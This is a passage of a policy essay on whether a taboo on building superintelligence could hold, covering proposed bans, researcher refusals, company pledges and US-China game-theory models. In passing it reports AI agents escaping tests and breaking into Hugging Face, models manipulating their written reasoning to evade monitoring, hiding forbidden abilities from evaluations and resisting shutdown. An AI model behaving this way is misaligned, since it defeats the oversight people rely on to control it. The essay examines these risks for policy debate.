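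Suppose the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2. AI accounts for more than half of that increase, so without it the rate would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress at least a third faster than it would otherwise have been. This is a substantial effect, but the tasks had clear goals, which may make them easier to improve on than most real work.

| Proposed line | Does it cover the model? | Reason |
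|---|---|---|
| US bill: beats humans in most domains | Arguably | Probably if the comparison is with an average adult, less clearly if it is with the best experts |
| US bill: could disempower humanity | Probably not | Nobody has shown that it could, but nobody can safely run a full test |
| US bill: precursor traits | Very probably | It accelerates AI research, and the sponsors say current models can automate it |
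| US bill: pause at 10^25 operations | Almost certainly | GPT-4 probably took about twice that amount in 2022 |
| Sobel's bill | Probably not | It falls short of the usual definition of superintelligence |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes, for a new model of that size | People could go on using existing models |
| Red line on self-replication | Probably, if the ability is enough | Much weaker models could copy themselves in 2024 |
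| Ban on recursive self-improvement | Only under a broad definition | People still direct the research |
| Amodei's speed limit | For 14 days | After that, the company may use it to improve its successors |

Reasonable people could dispute several of these answers, which is a bad sign for a taboo. A system can beat people in most domains and still fail at some simple tasks. Ganglani thinks no model on the market comes close to meeting the American bill's definition of superintelligence, because even the best fail at tasks a competent intern can do. Amodei, however, describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in "domain after domain". The bill's definition would have to specify which humans a system must beat, and at which tasks.

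### Does the American bill outlaw existing AI?

Schlangen's objection to the bill rests on the precursor traits. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill bans both traits. It is debatable whether METR's estimate shows AI "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers systems that automate research, with no such qualifier. Schlangen concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories already build. Criminal penalties would apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

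Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has said he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. It would leave smaller and simpler systems alone, but his reply does not answer the objection about the leading ones. A better defence is that the new department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, so a company might be able to change a model and keep it. Supporters could also argue that a precursor rule has to apply before superintelligence exists, and that current models are close enough to worry about.

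Schlangen seems right about the text. This is a problem for a taboo even if the law is wise, because millions of people already use these models and few of them feel they are doing anything wrong. Germany and Britain could outlaw poison gas in 1925 without asking their citizens to give up something they used at work every day. The sponsors could reduce the problem by banning only systems that conduct AI research without meaningful human direction, although companies would then argue about what counts as meaningful.

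### Can governments ban something that doesn't exist?

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches about the social effects of AI at Stanford, argues that governments cannot draw the line for a ban on superintelligence. But they drew a similar line for blinding lasers, as biologists have for mirror bacteria.

Kaplan's more serious argument is that a ban on superintelligence would have no workable boundary. He thinks intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and says that no test distinguishes superintelligent systems from current ones, or research on superintelligence from research on current systems. In his view, a government that took the ban seriously would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models. Looking for large data centres would not help, because they also stream films and process shopping orders. Kaplan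 writes that treating every one as a superintelligence project is like assuming that all speedboats off South America carry drugs.

Inspections could answer part of the argument about data centres. Satellite images can't show what a building is for, but someone with access to its chips can find out much more, which is why Scher and colleagues rely on inspections. The examples of mirror bacteria and blinding lasers don't help much with the rest of the argument, because both are clearly defined. A laser either is meant to blind people or isn't, whereas scientists might disagree for months about whether a new model is superintelligent.

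A law that lacks a perfect definition can instead ban features that are easier to recognize, but manufacturers then redesign the product. In 1994 the United States banned certain semi-automatic rifles, partly by listing features such as bayonet mounts. Gun makers removed the listed features and sold rifles that worked much the same. AI developers could similarly train a model not to reveal a forbidden ability in tests, or split one large system into several smaller ones that work together.

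Kaplan would rather regulate harmful uses. He thinks AI has no goals of its own, so even a superintelligent system would do nothing until instructed. If he is right, uncontrollable superintelligence is impossible and a ban would sacrifice benefits for nothing. Otherwise, rules about use might come too late. Much of the disagreement about where to draw the line is about whether AI would have its own goals.

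### What inspectors can measure and what people can condemn

A boundary that supports a taboo should let outsiders see a breach, spare useful AI, resist being passed in small steps, and sound wrong to an ordinary person. None of the proposals does well on all four:

| Line | Can outsiders see a breach? | Does it spare useful AI? | Can developers pass it by small steps? | Does crossing it sound wrong? |
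|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence itself | Not without an agreed test | Yes, if the definition is strict | Yes, easily | Yes |
| Precursor traits | Sometimes, by testing the model | No, as the US bill defines them | Yes, and some developers already have | Helping to design weapons does; speeding up research does not |
| Training computation | Yes, if inspectors can monitor chips | Existing and small models only | Not the number, but better algorithms defeat its purpose | No |
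| Unapproved self-replication | An escaped copy, perhaps; the ability only by testing | Mostly | Yes for the ability, less so for the act | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | Hardly, since it happens inside the company | Only under a narrow definition | Yes | Perhaps, once someone explains it |
| Speed limit | Only with access to company records | Yes | It permits them after a wait | No |

The limit on computation is the easiest to inspect but the least likely to provoke strong feelings, since few people will ever see a moral difference between 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Self-replication comes closest to being a definite act that people instinctively object to, but a ban on it would still allow a company to build a superintelligence that stayed on the company's own computers.

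Speed limits are also hard to verify, because outsiders cannot see a two-week gap in how a laboratory uses its own model. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown earlier in 2026, it acknowledged that companies would need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American.

Superintelligence is the easiest thing to condemn, but the word may not keep its meaning. Companies already use it in their names, and Roll Call reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that habit spread, a ban on superintelligence would sound to many people like a ban on AI. Campaigners might do better with "machines humans cannot control", a phrase from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The phrase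 makes clear what is wrong with building such machines, and it doesn't cover AI used for medical research or homework. A ban worded this way would also require the company to show that it had control.

The legal threshold in a ban does not have to match what people find morally wrong. People feel disgust at nuclear bombs, not at uranium enriched to 21 percent, but inspectors use the enrichment level to decide when to investigate. People could likewise condemn machines that humans cannot control, while inspectors used a limit on computation to decide which projects to inspect. This would work only if people regarded evading inspection as evidence of building such a machine, and if governments kept lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

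## AI researchers and executives who refuse or call for restraint

Outside inspectors would struggle to tell whether an AI company was close to building something it could not control. The company's own researchers would have a better idea, and the company cannot yet do without them. If enough of them came to see the work as disgraceful, they could stop it before any law did. Members of other professions have tried this, with mixed results.

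### A physicist, the doctors and Google's engineers

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on building one, and he left on Christmas Eve. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. The others tested the bomb less than seven months later. Rotblat recalled that some had stayed because they wanted to know whether it would work, and others because they feared for their careers. His departure did not slow the bomb, and because he left quietly, it could not have shamed anyone. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences on disarmament,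 with which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

American doctors have had more effect on executions. Since 1980 the American Medical Association has told doctors not to take part in them, which rules out prescribing the drugs or monitoring the prisoner. In 2006 two anaesthesiologists who had agreed to attend Michael Morales's execution withdrew at the last moment, after learning that they might have to step in if he woke up. California called off the execution and has not carried out another since, though lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology said it would withdraw certification from members who took part in lethal injections, so they could lose hospital jobs.

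Other states worked around the refusals. They used prison staff or paramedics, kept the names of willing doctors secret and passed laws to protect those doctors' licences. When drug companies also refused to supply drugs for executions, Alabama turned to nitrogen gas. The doctors made executions harder to carry out but did not end them, and the United States executed more than 40 people in 2025, the most in over a decade.

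In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let its contract lapse and promised not to design AI for weapons. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, above all the data company Palantir, whose Maven contract was worth up to about $1.3 billion by 2025. Google later became less tolerant of protest, firing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons.

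The doctors probably achieved the most because they could lose a licence or certificate and because killing a patient contradicts what most doctors think medicine is for. AI researchers have no licensing body. The Association for Computing Machinery has a code of ethics, but researchers don't need to be members to train a model. Many AI researchers also think building very capable AI is what their profession is for.

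### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

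The statement had 1,224 signatories by the next day, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, soon gave a total of 1,324. They included Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an early count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn:

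| Employer | Signatories | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

A larger share of senior researchers signed than these figures suggest. But nearly a quarter of the early signatories, 267 of 1,134, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They preferred not to be seen asking for restraint, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the statement.

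The signatories did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Dean Ball, who had objected to the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence and now worked at OpenAI, signed this one. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one.

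Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signatories were downplaying the danger. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, he wrote, the authorities would close it, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes the bridge could bring. Mowshowitz agrees that the danger is worse than the statement implies but thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because fewer people would have signed a plainer statement. That is probably true, but the vagueness also limits how much the statement can contribute to a taboo, because people could sign it without accusing their employer or themselves of anything.

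### September 2026

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, writing that no company had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed "for much longer". One reason was that one of OpenAI's checks on its models, reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, was becoming less reliable. Newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace.

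In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nine days earlier the company had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, the best it had released.

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and had signed the July statement. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, accusing both of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were racing because they trusted no one else to get there first. Within a day or so the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

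Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety but expected pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners, a narrower charge than the headlines suggested. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he never called the safety work fake, though he was leaving the industry.

Two senior colleagues agreed with him in public and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that employees' worry tended to increase with seniority. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found these replies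 more shocking than the resignation. His title is about as close to moral condemnation as a respectable critic has come, and he was responding to people who were trying to be honest about the danger.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive joined the calls for restraint. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said he had changed his mind about the speed of development because AI had begun to build its successors and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He still thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. But he argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

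Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same continuing access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

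He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The speed limits that he proposed in November kept to this.

Dario Amodei's rivals responded within hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman later said progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. Semafor reported that in July he had argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

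On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei asked governments to agree on common tests for loss of control and on keeping AI from building biological weapons. Neither is reported to have asked for a ban. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the council that the executives were admitting that preventing a disaster could not be left to them. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected new global rules, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

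Apart from Coxon, hardly any of these people refused to do anything. Most signatories of the July statement want someone to pace the work but keep building more capable systems in the meantime. The biologists who warned against mirror bacteria renounced their own goal, while Pachocki and Amodei want to reach theirs more carefully.

### Whom to shame

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, favors shaming everyone who works on such systems. In a 2023 essay he argued that a moral backlash could slow AI sooner than regulation would, because people can withdraw their respect, friendship, money and labour without waiting for legislation, and because disgust spreads across borders more easily than law. On this view, thoughtful employees should not be exempt, because their presence makes a company look more respectable and makes it easier to hire others.

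Hubinger's position shows why Miller's view is somewhat persuasive. If a chemist said that their company's product had a one in ten chance of killing everyone and then went back to work, most people would want an explanation. Marks's explanation was that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, but every company can say its competitors are less responsible.

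A narrower view would blame the people who decide what to build. An engineer who makes a chatbot answer medical questions more accurately has little control over whether the company pursues recursive self-improvement, and a recruiter or a member of the safety team has even less. Anti-tobacco campaigners similarly shifted their focus from smokers to manufacturers. Executives are also easier to name than several thousand employees, many of whom do work that few people would object to.

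Some people who share Miller's fears worry that shame might drive out the cautious employees first, because it works best on people with a conscience, and leave the company to those who care least. Marks and Hubinger would presumably be among the first to go, and the public would then know less about what Anthropic's own researchers believe. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has long advised that some jobs at leading AI companies can do good, particularly in safety, while warning about jobs that mainly make AI more capable.

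One weakness in the argument for staying is that cautious people have been joining and founding AI companies for years, and the race has only become faster. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI, partly over safety, and by September 2026 it was at least OpenAI's equal in the race. Leaving one employer is a poor substitute for giving up the work, and it can add a competitor, as Ilya Sutskever's company also shows.

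Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, objected instead that outside pressure can provoke resistance. His 2017 paper on promoting beneficial AI distinguished extrinsic measures, which use rules, penalties or rewards, from intrinsic ones, which make researchers want to build safe systems. Extrinsic measures can backfire because people who feel attacked defend their work and their group, and may dismiss a warning they would have accepted from a colleague. Baum therefore thought campaigners should study the social psychology of AI researchers before trying to change their behaviour.

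The events of 2026 partly support Baum. The statement that accused nobody attracted more than a thousand employees and the head of Anthropic, while the heads of the leading companies had not signed the 2025 call for a prohibition. Coxon's post fits Baum's argument less well, because it was a blunt accusation and senior colleagues still endorsed it. Within four days, the heads of the largest laboratories were publicly supporting a slower pace. Coxon was an insider who had signed the same statement as they had, which may have made the accusation easier to accept. Members of Congress were also threatening to act, so nobody can say how much the post changed executives' minds.

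Baum's argument is mainly about persuading researchers, but a taboo also works on people who remain unpersuaded. Few tobacco executives, for example, came to agree with their critics. Still, a taboo on building superintelligence would depend on researchers to report secret projects, and they would have less reason to help if they felt the public despised them all equally.

### Could the companies carry on without them?

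A refusal constrains a company only if the company cannot easily replace the people who refuse. Rotblat was one physicist among hundreds. Coxon was one of more than 5,000 employees at Anthropic, which can presumably fill the post at the salaries it offers. The effect would be much greater if everyone who signed the July statement left at once, because the signatories include the people who direct research at several companies.

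OpenAI's staff have shown how powerful a joint threat can be. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. But they were defending their chief executive, their shares and the company's future, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. People who refused to build superintelligence would give up all of these, and they would have to act together across rival companies, or a competitor would move ahead.

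Pay makes refusal harder. Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still holds shares in OpenAI. An employee who left after more time at Anthropic would keep the shares already earned but lose later ones, and would have a financial reason not to damage the company in public.

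Until 2024, OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of people who left without promising never to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, refused to make the promise and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI dropped them and let him keep his shares. Public embarrassment removed a penalty for dissent, which is a smaller achievement than stopping a project but makes later refusals less financially risky.

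The law protects employees who report dangers better than those who refuse to work. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids large developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger. It does not protect an engineer who refuses to work on the next model, and most American employers can fire someone for that. By contrast, a federal statute lets prison employees decline to take part in federal executions on moral or religious grounds. A similar rule for AI would let researchers refuse without losing their income, though a company could still assign the work to someone else.

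A company could also give a refused task to an AI system. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI said in early September it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", and that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code. Each such advance reduces the human labour that a strike could withdraw. Companies still need people to choose research directions, run data centres and approve large training runs, so a few refusals in those roles might matter more than hundreds elsewhere. But if AI research becomes fully automated, a company could proceed with the consent of very few people. A professional taboo would have to form before then, while researchers can still stop the work by refusing to do it.

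### Whose interests does restraint serve?

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt by companies to control the rules that bind them. Berkowitz suggested a related motive, that the companies may have no other way to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as the ban Bernie Sanders had proposed nine days before Amodei's essay.

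Karpf argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. A law requiring outside evaluators would make its rivals do something Anthropic had already agreed to, and a coordinated slowdown would come while Anthropic was ahead. Karpf expects the company to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. There is some precedent for this. According to a caption in The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks.

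Lobbying is another reason for suspicion. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement. That may help explain why the signatories asked for government tools but asked nothing of OpenAI.

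Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. In the post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and are more frightened in private. He had given up his Anthropic shares, so he had little to gain by saying this. Telling future shareholders that the product may kill them is also an odd way to market it, though the warning does imply that the product is very powerful.

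Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 looks like a better answer to the charge. He said the company had too much safety work to do. But Nolan had reported a few days earlier that the share sale was already slipping towards 2027, so Altman may not have given up much.

The fear is probably real, though the proposals probably also serve the companies' interests. That alone does not discredit them, since the chemical industry's support for the ban on chemical weapons was self-interested too. But a company that kept to the agreed pace could present its superintelligence project as the responsible one, and its researchers would have less reason to feel ashamed of working on it.

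### Fear without disgrace

The leading companies and their researchers pursue superintelligence openly, so there is no taboo by the first two of the five tests. The only people described here who concealed anything were the anonymous signatories and, if Coxon is right, executives who hide how afraid they are. A taboo would make people in the profession embarrassed to build such a system, but some seem more embarrassed to ask for restraint.

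The burden of proof has begun to shift toward those who want to keep scaling. In 2023, someone who wanted a slowdown had to explain why. By September 2026, Pachocki thought that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". But his own company kept training, and it decided for itself whether it was confident enough.

Coxon made a real sacrifice to punish his employer, which is more than most outsiders have done. Nobody is known to have lost a job, a prize or a conference invitation for helping to build a more powerful model. The doctors' example suggests that such penalties matter, because anaesthesiologists had more reason to avoid executions once their board threatened to revoke their certificates.

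Restraint has lasted only briefly when there was something to gain by abandoning it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated how their agents had escaped from tests, which must have slowed their work. But OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model less than six weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

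## Rivalry between the United States and China, and how a taboo could backfire

American AI executives who ask for a slower pace usually add that China must slow down too. If people in only one of the two countries came to see building an uncontrollable system as disgraceful, the taboo might just change which country built one. Realists doubt that shame would stop either government.

### Weapons that states can spare

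Governments could do without most of the weapons they have given up. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it renounced biological ones, and armies that accepted the ban on blinding lasers still had rifles. The nine nuclear powers have kept the weapon they think protects them. Even when the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, it did not have to give them up. A realist would conclude that disgrace can tip a government toward giving up a weapon of doubtful value, but not one it thinks its survival depends on.

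Superintelligence might be worth more than any of these weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compares the only country that had it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a country might be able to find an enemy's missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, in which case the enemy's nuclear weapons would no longer deter it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang took charge of Meta's superintelligence division a few months after the paper came out.

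Suspicion that its rival would gain a decisive lead may be enough to make a government build superintelligence, because nobody will rescue it if it guesses wrong. Not everyone expects such a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

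A norm against building superintelligence might hold while the technology was far off and fail once it came within reach. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of a superintelligence to avoid falling behind.

### When winning is no advantage

Constructivists reply that governments' ideas about a technology affect whether they count it as an advantage. A system that its owner cannot control gives the owner no power over anyone. Rendall and colleagues accept that a state with controlled superintelligence might dominate all the others, but point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might dominate every state, including its maker. A government that believed this would not want to build the system, and would be nearly as worried about a rival building it.

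A realist could agree with that much, since survival comes before power. Constructivists add that leaders come to believe it through scientists' warnings, accidents and the declining reputation of people who dismiss the danger. The risk that officials will tolerate has varied. Before the first nuclear test, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton thought the chance of igniting the atmosphere should be no higher than three in a million. A 10 percent risk is more than 30,000 times that limit.

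If Americans keep saying that China is racing to build superintelligence, China may decide that it has to. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing now. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. This evidence is limited, because public statements would not reveal a secret program, and the head of Alibaba has announced plans for superintelligence.

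The constructivist reply depends on leaders thinking that they would lose control, and a president who trusts American engineers may not think so.

### What Washington and Beijing said

In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in China to hold official talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who called the countries "two leading AI powers" and said they needed to work together.

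Amodei's essay of 12 September made this harder. He wrote that a global slowdown would require China's cooperation, but also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad.

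ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) describes the response. Guo said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States was restricting China's access to computing power. China evidently saw the plan as another unequal rule for great powers, although Guo did not reject cooperation. Relations were already poor that week because American security agencies had just accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly.

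On 13 September, Trump also played down calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

Within two weeks, the two governments nevertheless agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials had discussed AI during trade negotiations before Xi visited Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. The two sides signed no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

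The White House also said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That would make the meaning of "superintelligence" even less clear.

Trump's tone on AI kept changing that autumn. In October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) reports that he wanted the risks managed carefully but would resist rules that stifled the technology. Xi called for cooperation on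 safety at the same event, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The two presidents also met privately in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. An unconfirmed report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI and had discussed superintelligence without defining it. A few days later, the Washington think tank Brookings held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?*, about how the two countries were moving ahead with the dialogue and the incident channel.

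Trump had moved from calling the danger a hoax to saying that somebody should manage it, but he still put the competition with China first. China was publicly more open to joint rules, which is an easier position for the country that is behind to take. Neither Trump nor China's leader is reported to have said that building superintelligence would be wrong.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline implies that the dangerous activity will continue, and both countries did keep building missiles. But they also agreed that summer to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, so talking about accidents can lead to limits on the activity itself.

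### How much stigma would it take?

A simple example with invented numbers shows how strong the stigma would have to be. Suppose each of two countries decides whether to build superintelligence. Building it alone is worth 100. There is a probability r of losing control, which lowers each country's payoff by 500, whoever is to blame. If neither builds, both get 0. Stigma lowers a builder's payoff by c, perhaps through lost trade, allies and recruits.

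If its rival abstains, a country can expect 100 − 500r − c from building superintelligence, where r is the risk and c is the penalty from stigma. It therefore holds back when c is at least 100 − 500r. At a 10 percent risk, the penalty has to be at least 50, half the value of success. At 20 percent, no stigma is necessary because the risk alone reduces the expected gain to zero.

The result is very different if the rival is already racing. Suppose a second project adds no danger, so the country faces the same expected loss of 500r whether it joins or not. Joining gives it a half share worth 50, while staying out leaves it behind, a loss of 50. c must therefore reach 100, the difference between the two, however high the risk is. Even a government that expects a catastrophe has no selfish reason to stay out if it thinks it cannot prevent one.

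Changing the assumptions changes the amount of stigma required:

| Situation | Stigma needed at r = 10% | Stigma needed at r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rival abstains | 50 | 0 |
| Rival abstains, and the builder wins the prize only if it keeps control | 40 | 0 |
| Rival races, and a second project adds no danger | 100 | 100 |
| Rival races, but falling behind costs nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Rival races, and each project has its own separate risk r | 55 | 20 |

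In the last row, joining the race raises the total risk from r to 2r − r², so the danger again matters to the decision to join. This may be the most realistic case, since either of two hurried projects could cause an accident. Campaigners could therefore do some good by persuading a government that joining a race makes it more dangerous.

Each country's choice can also depend on what it expects the other to do. With a 10 percent risk and a stigma of 60, each holds back if it expects the other to, but in the third row, each races if it expects the other to race. A moderate taboo would then work only if the two governments could reassure each other that they would hold back, and inspections might help more with that than stronger condemnation.

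The stigma also has to be strong enough in both countries. Suppose it is 60 for the United States and 20 for China, again with a 10 percent risk and no added danger from a second project. China builds, because deterring it would take a stigma of 50. Once China is racing, the United States would need a stigma of 100 to stay out, so it builds too. The American taboo would have changed nothing, and the same would be true with the countries reversed.

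These calculations use the risk that leaders perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. A government that puts the chance of losing control at 1 percent would need a stigma of 95 to hold back from building superintelligence, even if its rival abstained.

### Pausing out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues leave stigma out of their model of a moratorium and still find that two states may choose to pause. One reason is that pausing in their model does not mean giving up superintelligence. Each state proceeds as safely as possible, and one of them eventually wins. If the rivals are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a joint pause is worth half a safe victory to each, whereas mutual restraint in the example above is worth nothing. The model therefore describes a delay better than a permanent decision not to build superintelligence. A taboo that would lapse once someone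 could prove that superintelligence can be controlled is closer to a delay, provided that governments expect such a proof.

The model's results are less encouraging when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would have an 88 percent chance of winning if both states raced or both paused. The other state can raise its chance from 12 to about 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If the winner takes everything and there is little uncertainty, the formulas imply that the leader pauses and the other state races whenever a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion", and it is a reason to include the leader's rivals in any agreement.

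In the model, doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing more attractive. Evenly matched rivals can begin to trust each other to pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a victory is good. When the uncertainty doubles, that threshold falls to about 0.8 times. Rapid progress in AI removes that doubt, so it may make restraint harder unless it also frightens leaders.

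In the model, each state is a single player making one decision. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real American president faces an election every four years and may care more about the next one than about the country's long-term interest.

### Deterrence by sabotage

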